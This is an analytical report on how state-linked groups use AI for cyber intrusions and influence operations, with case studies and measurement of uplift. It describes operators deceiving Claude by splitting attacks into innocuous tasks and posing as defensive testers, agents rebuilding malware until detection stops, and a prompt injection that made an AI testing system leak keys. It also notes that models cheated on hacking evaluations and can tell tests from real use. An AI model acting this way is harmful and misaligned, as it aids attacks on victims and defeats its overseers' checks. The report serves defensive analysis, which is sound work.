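# AI in State-Linked Hacking and Influence Campaigns: Evidence on Uplift, Detection and Attribution

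## What counts as a state-linked AI operation, and what is uplift?

States now use AI to help them break into foreign computer networks and run covert propaganda. A state-linked AI operation is a hacking or influence campaign in which a state body, or a contractor, proxy or aligned group serving a state's aims, uses AI models for part of the work. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind commercial chatbots, which write text and computer code on request. An agent is a model that uses software tools over many steps with little prompting from a person.

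The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, cited AI companies' own security analyses as evidence that state-associated groups were using AI in cyber operations. Seven months later, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by suspected state hackers and state propaganda institutions. There is therefore little doubt that states use AI, but it is harder to establish how much they gain from it. Uplift, the usual word for this gain, is how much more an actor achieves with AI than it would without it.

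### How an intrusion proceeds

Intruders work through a sequence of steps called the attack chain. They begin with reconnaissance, finding out which organisations hold what they want, who works for them and which of their systems can be reached from the internet. A model can read public sources in bulk and turn them into a list of targets. Next, the intruders gain access by phishing (tricking someone into handing over a login), using stolen passwords or exploiting a flaw in software. AI can write the phishing message in the victim's language, build the fake sign-in page or search a program for flaws.

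The first machine intruders reach is seldom the one they want. They look for more passwords, move from machine to machine, hide from security software and leave themselves a way back in. An AI agent can run the commands for this itself, read the output and choose the next move. The intrusion ends in theft or in damage, such as wiping or disabling systems. Stolen data is of little use until it has been sorted, which AI also does. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage actor who used AI at every stage, including to organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. None of the intrusions Anthropic describes depended on a technique wholly new to defenders, but AI reduced the human work involved.

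Analysts describe these steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. MITRE (2026), the American research organisation that maintains it, says it is "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is an aim, such as moving through the network, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Many techniques have sub-techniques. The current version, version 20, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for ordinary business networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Older analyses list 14 tactics because they predate version 19, which split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026).

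The catalogue lists individual techniques but has covered less about how attackers combine them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared misuse of Claude with version 18 and found no entry for an agent that carries an attack from one stage to the next on its own. The actor with the highest risk score used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk actors. It stood out because of its scaffold, the software around a model that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Version 20 has since added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques.

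### How an influence operation proceeds

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines influence operations as efforts to influence public or political debate and decision-making that rely at least partly on covert activity. Under this definition, a foreign ministry that publishes its view of a neighbour's election is engaged in ordinary diplomacy, but publishing the same text under the name of an invented local journalist would be part of an influence operation.

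The operators start by choosing an audience, a grievance and a message. Anthropic found actors using Claude for campaign plans, doctrine manuals and databases of people to target. The operators then create personas, using AI for the biographies and profile photographs. They also use it to draft articles, translate them or rewrite genuine journalism with a slant. To distribute this content they need websites, social media accounts or a broadcaster, and a model can write the software that schedules posts and makes new accounts look established. Finally, they use fake accounts to like and repost the material, hoping that real people will engage with it. This is the step where AI can least guarantee success, and most of the content Anthropic traced drew little or no genuine engagement.

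Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale because outsiders can rarely measure whether an influence operation changed people's minds. They do not know what the operators wanted, they have no opinion polls from before and after, and many other things sway opinion at the same time. But they can track whether a message spreads from one community to another, and the scale uses this to sort operations into six categories.

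| Category | How far the message has travelled | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread beyond the starting point | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
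| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians who repeat it | The actor Woody Harrelson sharing a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after whose release senior party staff resigned |

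A Breakout Scale rating describes an operation at one moment and can later rise or fall. It also measures potential impact rather than success. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring firearms. That is enough for Category Six, although fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters turned up. The scale can also underrate operations. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that seek to go viral and misses those that build relationships inside a community without seeking wide exposure. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) defines influence more strictly, as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. Few investigators of live operations can show such a change,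 so the Breakout Scale remains the common measure.

### Degrees of state link

The people behind a campaign may be officers of an intelligence or military service, or staff of another state institution such as a propaganda office or state broadcaster. They may also be contractors or commercial firms that a state hires, or proxies that it funds or steers while keeping a formal distance. Others are sympathisers, who act on their own for a cause the state shares. State control weakens from each group to the next, and links to the state become harder to prove.

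The Atlantic Council (2021) counts an influence operation as geopolitical if a state actor coordinates or supports it and it serves that actor's interests. A sympathiser's operation meets only the second condition, so including aligned groups makes "state-linked" a broader category. A claim about this broader category means little without an indication of how strong the link to the state is. Shared interests alone are weak evidence of such a link. Anthropic found a one-man fake-news operation in Bangladesh whose stories partly suited Indian interests, but found no sign that any state had directed or funded it.

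Detection and attribution are separate tasks, and one can succeed where the other fails. Detection means establishing that something is wrong, for instance that an intruder is in the network or that supposedly independent accounts are acting together. Attribution means judging who is responsible, and it should carry a stated level of confidence. In a case from Anthropic, near-identical articles appearing within three minutes of each other revealed a network of about 70 fake news sites, and shared hosting helped lead investigators to a French advertising agency. The agency's customer remained unknown. Even a correct attribution may therefore identify only the firm that did the work and not the state, if any, that paid for it.

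### Uplift as a number

Suppose that a share *p₁* of attempts succeed with AI and a share *p₀* without it, and that the successful attempts take an average time of *t₁* with AI and *t₀* without. Researchers then report uplift in up to three ways:

- the difference in success rates, *p₁ − p₀*, in percentage points
- the ratio of success rates, *p₁ / p₀*
- the ratio of completion times, *t₀ / t₁*

A ratio and a percentage-point difference can give different impressions of the same result. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent is a threefold increase, but only two points. A rise from 60 to 80 per cent is twenty points, with a ratio of 1.3. A ratio alone also doesn't show where the actor started. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a trial with a ratio of 2.53 for one Claude model.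 That ratio would fit a rise from 4 to 10 per cent as well as one from 30 to 76.

Completion times can also mislead, because they exist only for people who finish. In a trial by the research institute RAND, novices who completed a hacking challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, though the result was not statistically significant (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). If AI helps weaker participants finish, their slow times enter the AI group's average and the ratio understates how much AI helped. On tasks that almost nobody completes with or without AI, none of the three measures is very useful.

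How much a state gains from AI depends heavily on what it can already do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that, with biological weapons, state actors may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but even a modest gain could matter more given their specialists, data and infrastructure. The same should hold for hacking. An intelligence service that already gets into 80 of every 100 targets can get into at most 25% more, but the remaining 20 may be the best-defended ministries.

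The word "uplift" implies improvement, but AI can also leave people no better off or make them worse. Organisations also use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

### Compared with what?

Measured uplift depends heavily on what help the group without AI has. Suppose 50 per cent of people with AI complete a task. If 10 per cent complete it with no help at all, uplift is 40 percentage points, or fivefold. If the control group can search the web, perhaps 35 per cent finish, and uplift falls to 15 points, or 1.4 times. If the control group has the automated tools that professional hackers already use and 45 per cent finish, uplift is only 5 points, although the AI performs the same in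 all three cases.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some control groups had basic internet search or non-AI tools, and others could consult human experts. The right control depends on the actor. Web search is a fair comparison for a lone sympathiser, whereas an intelligence service would otherwise rely on trained colleagues and its own toolkit. Some actors can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. Where a good one is available, a company's newest model provides uplift only to the extent that it is better.

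It is also getting harder to keep a control group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that search engines now have AI built in, and participants can also use a chatbot outside study hours. Both tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups. Under *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a sound claim should specify the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the period, and the size of the effect with its uncertainty. A claim that can't specify all of these usually goes beyond its evidence.

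Investigators of real attacks have no control group, so Anthropic looks instead at speed, scale and depth, meaning roughly how fast the actor works, how many victims it can handle at once, and how far it gets into a system or a technical problem. An intruder who turns one stolen login into full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours is plainly fast, but experts can only estimate whether the same intruder would have needed a day or a month without AI.

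### Where the evidence comes from

Some of the evidence comes from tests of a model alone. Researchers give it hacking puzzles or have it attack a simulated network, and they can repeat the tests on each new model. These tests measure what the model can do, which may be more or less than what a person gets out of it. The scores can also be too low or too high. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. Cheating, on the other hand, can inflate scores. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran five leading models 475 times each on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat.

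Trials with people come closest to measuring uplift as defined above, because they randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. But researchers cannot recruit the officers of a hostile intelligence service, so students and security professionals stand in for them. Researchers must also narrow the task to a few routes to make the study feasible, and finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Paskov and colleagues add that a model may change while a study is running. Trials are also slow; RAND published its results in May 2026 from sessions that had ended in January. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the AI available by April had made hacking abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had.

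Reports of real misuse are the only evidence of what attackers do, and they come largely from the companies whose products the attackers used. The cases are far from a random sample. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, chosen because the company knew enough about them to map their techniques, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk they observed. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are notable and novel, not typical misuse. It can observe an influence operation only until the content is published, and then depends on outside research. Actors who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no usage records with any developer, and a well-resourced state service has strong reasons to work that way.

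## How have states and their proxies used AI in hacking?

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI named five state-affiliated hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models: two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Russian group, part of military intelligence, researched satellite communications and radar imaging. One of the Chinese groups translated technical papers, and the Iranian and North Korean groups drafted phishing messages. All five got help with scripts, short programs that automate routine tasks. OpenAI concluded that its models gave the groups little beyond what other tools already offered, and Microsoft had seen no new kind of attack.

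By late 2025, some state hackers were using AI agents to carry out much of an intrusion. Most of their techniques are still old, but people now do less of the work, and some groups attempt things they probably lacked the skill or staff to do before.

### Research, translation and code

Hackers still mostly use AI as other people do, asking chatbots for help with looking things up and fixing things that don't work, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May. The table lists state-linked groups from that report and from Google's September 2026 edition. For the September findings, it relies on SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). Analysts use "nexus" to link a group to a country without naming the agency responsible.

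| Group | Link to a state | What it used AI for |
|---|---|---|
| APT27 | China-nexus | Writing software to manage a network of relay devices, probably to hide where intrusions come from |
| UNC2814 | Suspected China-nexus | Looking for flaws in the software of routers and similar devices |
| Basin Castle | China-nexus | Profiling valuable targets, writing and translating lures, writing malware, fixing commands that fail inside a victim's network |
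| Ravine Castle (APT24) | China-nexus | All stages of an attack, from gathering intelligence to building tools, and also propaganda |
| Calanque Ion (APT42) | Iran-backed | Finding email addresses, researching targets, translating material for lures |
| APT45 | North Korea | Analysing known software flaws and checking whether exploits for them work |
| Midnight Neptune (UNC1069) | North Korea-nexus | Supporting cryptocurrency theft |

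In nearly every case in the table, AI sped up work that intelligence services could already do by hiring translators and programmers. APT45 comes closest to an exception, because it sent thousands of repetitive prompts to work through known flaws one after another. Google's analysts think the resulting stock of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI.

State hackers have also begun to build models into malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described malware that changes its behaviour while running. One example in *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a summary by a member of Google's team, is PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian military intelligence group APT28 used in live operations. Malware normally carries its instructions with it, which gives defenders something to recognise, but PROMPTSTEAL queries a language model for instructions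 during the attack. The weakness of this new design is that it depends on an outside service, which the provider can cut off.

Other hackers with links to Russia used AI for an old trick, padding malware with harmless code to disguise it. LONGSTREAM, a program aimed at Ukrainian organisations, checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places only as camouflage. Google calls much of this work experimental. Its February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which covers the last quarter of 2025, still described the gains from AI mainly as productivity in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development.

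### Running most of an intrusion

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the hands-on hacking. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for actors who misuse AI). The report does not give the evidence for a link to the Chinese state, and in September 2026 Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored".

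The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which would be about one target in six if "a handful" means five.

The operators built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also posed as employees of real security firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive tests. An attack then went through these steps:

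1. A person chose the target. Claude mapped its systems and looked for weak points, working on several organisations at once.
2. Claude found a flaw, wrote code to exploit it and checked that the code would work. A person read the findings and approved the attack.
3. Inside the network, Claude collected passwords and tried them on other machines. A person reviewed the passwords and authorised access to the most sensitive systems.
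4. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence. A person decided what to take.

Claude kept written records throughout, so the operators could stop and resume an attack or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams.

The model also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check every result, which used up some of the time they had saved. In November 2025 Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

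The novelty was that a model read the result of each step and chose the next, inside several organisations' networks in parallel. The techniques were not new, most of the tools were open-source security programs, and automated scanning was routine long before language models. A well-staffed intelligence service could have done the same work with more people, so AI mainly replaced labour here.

### How autonomous was GTG-1002?

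Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work on its own, and that people contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. It based these figures on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but did not define a unit of work.

The share of the campaign's work done by Claude depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic gives times for two parts of the campaign. Finding and exploiting a flaw took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of a person's. Extracting a database took two to six hours of Claude's time and 5 to 20 minutes of a person's. People therefore accounted for about 1 to 14 per cent of the time in these examples, a lower range than the 10 to 20 per cent implied by the headline estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. But people also picked the targets, approved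 the attacks and chose what to steal, so their share of the decisions was much larger. They also built the scaffold, which took skill but hardly counts as tactical work. The headline estimate could therefore be accurate without showing whether amateurs could have run the same campaign.

Critics' more basic complaint was that they could not check Anthropic's account. The report names no victims, reproduces none of the operators' prompts and includes no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as internet addresses or file fingerprints) that let other defenders search their own systems for the same intruder. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont was among those who objected to the missing indicators. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic also had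 to correct its web announcement, which first said the attack made thousands of requests per second and now says it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic says in its report that it notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities, so some outsiders could have tested its claims, even if the public could not. It published indicators for several later cases in its September 2026 report.

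Later evidence has made the central claim more credible. Google's May report describes a suspected China-linked actor that used two agent frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike kept a running record of the target's exposed systems and switched between scanning tools on its own, while Strix looked for flaws and checked them. Anthropic says every type of actor it has investigated now works roughly as GTG-1002 did, partly because free frameworks reproduce much of the scaffold. This evidence doesn't confirm the 80 to 90 per cent figure, but the general method was evidently real and other groups could use it.

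### Rebuilding malware after detection

When a security company learns to recognise a group's hacking tools, the group has to build new ones, which takes time and money. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor in Anthropic's September report, used AI to make this rebuilding quick and inexpensive.

Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting that links this actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The actor targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies.

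The actor's AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware. When a product flagged a program, the agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer flagged it. They then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use. Other automated workflows registered web addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the agents' instructions.

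AI also ran commands inside victims' networks, under the actor's direction, and helped it keep its access to email accounts. The thefts were substantial:

- the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components
- a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, which the actor spent several days taking apart to learn about its design, its suppliers and an unannounced product
- email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office
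- more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa

The actor targeted travellers by breaking into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi and redirecting guests to servers that offered them malware. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026, which gives some outside support to at least one part of Anthropic's account.

Hackers have always modified malware to avoid detection, and for decades they have used automatic tools to do it. GTG-20006 sped up this practice, but the speed may matter more here than it does for phishing or translation. A security company has to analyse each new piece of malware, write a rule to recognise it, check that the rule doesn't flag harmless software and send it to customers. If an attacker's agents can undo that work within hours, the company puts in most of the effort and gains very little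 time. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders".

That conclusion is partly a forecast. Anthropic says attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory", and the case study does not report how long a rebuild took or how often it worked. The method defeats only defences that recognise particular files, so it does not hide what the intruder does next, such as exporting an entire mailbox.

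### Finding new flaws

The most valuable flaw for a hacker is a zero-day, which the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Finding one used to require scarce experts, so this is the ability AI could most plausibly give a group that lacked it.

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. Criminals, not a state, were behind it. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication on a popular open-source system administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google alerted the software's maker and may have stopped them.

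Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. It cites the style of the code, which had tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. The type of flaw gives some support to the idea that a model found it. A programmer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Conventional scanning tools tend to miss such mistakes because they cause no crash, but a model that can work out what the code is meant to do is more likely to notice them.

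Anthropic's September report describes a more ambitious effort by GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, in southern China. The group's link to the state is uncertain. It collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic does not name an agency behind the group. Two members were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company.

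The group's agents unpacked the software of network and security devices, searched it for suspicious code, identified possible flaws and wrote exploits for them. They tested each exploit on a copy of the product in the group's lab and revised it until it worked. A single workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Many possible flaws turn out to be harmless or unusable, so this figure is not directly comparable to Google's count of zero-days that attackers exploited anywhere in 2025, which averaged eight a month. The group did confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product of the kind that organisations install to detect intruders.

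GTG-10007 targeted about 50 organisations and breached several, including an education technology company and a retailer. It also obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Yet Anthropic says that the operators' hands-on hacking was exclusively against victims in China, which is odd for a group that spies on foreign governments. A system like this would help a large intelligence service with its own researchers find more zero-days sooner, but it may have been what made zero-day research possible for a small team that includes students.

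AI can also exploit software flaws that the maker has only just fixed. In the November 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google described what its analysts believe to be the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. The system compared widely used software before and after each update, worked out from the changes what had been wrong, wrote an exploit and used it on organisations that had not yet installed the update (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). People built the system but, unlike GTG-1002's operators a year earlier, did not have to approve its attacks.

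Hackers have studied updates in this way for many years, but AI did it continuously and without supervision. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state, and the Russian-language comments in the code show at most what language its developers used. The case isn't evidence of state hacking, but a state could copy the method. Google also reported that a China-linked group was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

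Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year. AI may explain part of the rise, but the count alone doesn't show how much. Counts of published exploits can also mislead. The makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

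### Making up for limited skill

Most of the groups in Anthropic's cases were skilled at programming. In May 2026 the Finnish security company WithSecure disclosed a much less skilled group, which it calls GREYVIBE (WithSecure, 2026). The group has attacked Ukrainian soldiers, government bodies and businesses since at least August 2025. Hassan Nejad's report, *GREYVIBE*, rates the group's skill as low to moderate.

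One persistent GREYVIBE campaign used fake websites for Ukrainian adult clubs. The operators used AI to generate pictures for the sites and to help build them. They posed as women on Telegram, including in local dating channels, and sent men to the sites, which infected their phones and computers. Victims included Ukrainian combatants, many of them in Kharkiv. Later versions of the sites offered a live call that could record a victim's voice and video.

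WithSecure found signs that the group had used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the image generator Ideogram. The group used AI to disguise malware, set up servers and write commands for machines it had already infected. AI probably also helped write all of LegionRelay, one of the group's main spying programs.

LegionRelay had design flaws that exposed part of the system behind it, which let WithSecure watch the group's activity for an extended period. Inexperienced programmers make such mistakes without AI too, so AI may not have caused these. But the case suggests that AI's help to a group like this one has limits. The group could produce working spyware, but evidently did not notice that the spyware exposed their operation.

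Hassan Nejad has high confidence that GREYVIBE's activity serves Russian state interests, but the group's relationship with the Russian state is unclear. It also appears to have ties to cybercrime, and it installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' machines. It might be a state-backed team that has absorbed criminals, a criminal group taking orders from the state, or a mixture of the two.

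GREYVIBE used fake romantic interest to deceive soldiers and spyware to target phones, neither of which is new. AI let the group, whose ability was modest, build its own websites, disguises and malware, and replace them often. Hassan Nejad thinks AI helped fill gaps in the group's skills. If he is right, GREYVIBE gained more from AI, relative to where it started, than an established intelligence service would have. However, criminals also sell ready-made spyware, so the group may not have needed AI to get it.

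### Cryptocurrency theft and hijacked AI tools

North Korea's hackers steal cryptocurrency to raise money for the state. Around 29 October 2026, they took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. Two days later, the FBI publicly blamed North Korea and linked the theft to a North Korean hacking campaign known as TraderTraitor (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*).

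*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the thieves spent the following days moving the money through thousands of transactions that appeared to be automated. Radcliffe also reported that Binance was investigating an engineer's compromised laptop. Ordinary scripts can automate transactions, and a compromised laptop would be a familiar way into a company, so neither detail shows that AI made the theft possible or sped it up. The evidence of AI use is stronger for Midnight Neptune, the North Korea-nexus group that Google linked to cryptocurrency theft.

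Intruders can also use a victim's own AI tools against it. Companies often give these tools access to code, internal documents or other systems, so an intruder who takes control of a tool may be able to use that access without breaking into each system separately.

Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group, with no reported link to a state, that planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system. The system disclosed its passwords and access keys, including keys to several providers' AI models. The group used the stolen keys to continue its attacks at the victim's expense.

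A victim's AI tool that acts on written instructions gives intruders a new way to exploit hijacked software and stolen passwords. This complicates the idea of uplift, because comparing what a group can do with and without its own chatbot would miss what it gains from its victims' AI.

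## How much of attackers' work does AI do across many cases?

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, above all to write and disguise malware. Few used it to work inside a victim's network. The analysis is a better guide to what most attackers do with AI than individual cases, which companies publicise because they are unusual.

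### What the banned accounts did

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, and the study included only the well-documented ones. Guru and colleagues summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques in it and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics.

| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
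|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from an infected machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Gaining higher privileges or causing damage | 22.5% |
| Moving from machine to machine in a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

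Four late-stage attack tactics (gaining privileges, moving through the network, sending data out and causing damage) made up only 8.7 per cent of all observations. Attacks on cloud systems were also less common than in ordinary intrusions.

These figures have several possible explanations. Attackers may prefer their existing tools once they are inside a network, where a mistake could expose them. Claude may refuse more of the requests that come late in an attack, or Anthropic may ban an account before the attack gets that far.

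The counts also do not measure how much of the work AI did. The data has about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so each observation seems to record only that an account used a technique, not how often. If so, someone who asked Claude to fix one line of malware would count the same as someone who had it write the whole program.

### How the risk score works

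Guru and colleagues also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100. They add up points for three components:

- **Threat (0 to 35 points)** covers how clearly the person intended harm, how skilled they were, how they tried to avoid detection and what other intelligence showed about them. Claude grades the person's skill from their prompts and use of tools.
- **Vulnerability (0 to 35 points)** covers how far the model could help with the requested harm and how the person reached it. Claude Code and the API, a connection that lets other software use the model, score highest because they make automation easier.
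- **Impact (0 to 30 points)** covers the actual or potential consequences, which investigators and automated classifiers assess.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, where vulnerability usually means a weakness in the victim's defences. If any of the three is zero, so is the risk. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since malware that cannot get into a network does no damage there.

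Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve defenders' attention, and a score of zero can hide something important. They give two examples: a novice who accidentally creates a self-spreading exploit, and an attacker who has working malware but no known victim. The table compares these two invented cases with an attacker who scores 40 per cent of the maximum on every component. The last column shows the product of the component scores, each taken as a fraction of its maximum, on a scale of 0 to 100.

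| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with an accidental exploit | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Attacker with malware but no known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Attacker with moderate scores throughout | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6.4 |

Multiplication ranks the moderate attacker first and does not flag the other two, whereas addition ranks both higher. The drawback of addition is that a high ARiES score does not mean an attack is likely to work. In practice, the attacker with malware would probably get some impact points for potential harm, so zeros should be less common than in the example.

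### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Nearly all of these accounts were in the medium band. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecommunications company, used an 11-month version of the same data with 793 accounts. Fewer than 1 per cent of them, or at most seven, rated high or critical. GTG-1002, which scored 100, was a rare exception.

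The accounts' activity changed much less than their risk ratings. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Activity shifted modestly towards work inside networks. Searching for user accounts there rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while phishing fell by 8.6 per cent and developing tools by 12 per cent. The threshold between low and medium risk is close to the middle of the scores, so a small rise in many accounts' scores could move a large share of accounts from low to medium risk.

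Scores could also rise without any change in what attackers asked for. An account can get more vulnerability points for the same request if the model is more capable, or if the user switches from the chat window to Claude Code, which 80 per cent of the accounts used. Switching probably had little effect, though, because people who used only chat had much the same risk scores as those who used only the API or coding tools.

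Better detection may also have contributed to the increase. For every low-risk account, the sample contained 0.50 accounts of medium risk or higher in the first half and 1.28 in the second. As a rough calculation, if the mix of attackers had stayed the same and detection explained the whole increase, the riskier accounts' chance of entering the sample, relative to low-risk accounts, would have had to grow about 2.5 times. That is a lot for one year, so attackers' behaviour or the models they used probably changed as well.

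Guru and colleagues' sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and then selected for their detail, so it cannot establish their other conclusion, that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

### Does skill still matter?

Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (r = 0.28) between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the ARiES score, although security teams have traditionally treated skill as a sign of danger. Differences in skill account for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. They took skill out of the score first to avoid partly correlating it with itself.

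The number of techniques an account used was an equally weak guide to its risk, with a correlation of 0.27. The number also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Using AI to move through a network was the strongest marker of a high risk score. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because investigators would naturally judge activity inside a live network more harmful.

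Anthropic concludes that AI now lets less skilled people do work that used to require expertise. This is plausible, and GREYVIBE seems to be one example. But the weak correlation between skill and danger is not strong evidence for it. Claude's grades for skill are presumably imprecise, which would make the correlation look weaker than it is. Anthropic is also more likely to notice people who are obviously skilled or obviously dangerous, so the sample will contain few who are neither. Leaving them out could make skill and danger look less closely related than they are among attackers in general.

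The score doesn't measure uplift either, because nobody knows what these people would have achieved without Claude. A skilled attacker and a novice could both score 50 even if the skilled one could easily have written the same malware alone.

### Who is missing from the sample

The study does not separate state-linked accounts from the rest, but they were probably a minority. In Verizon's much larger collection of data breaches, state-affiliated groups were behind close to 15 per cent of the breaches with a known type of outside attacker, and organised criminals were behind most of the others. The averages for the 832 accounts therefore mainly describe other kinds of attacker. AI could do less of the work for state-linked groups, because they have more expertise, or more of it, because they have more staff to build a scaffold like GTG-1002's.

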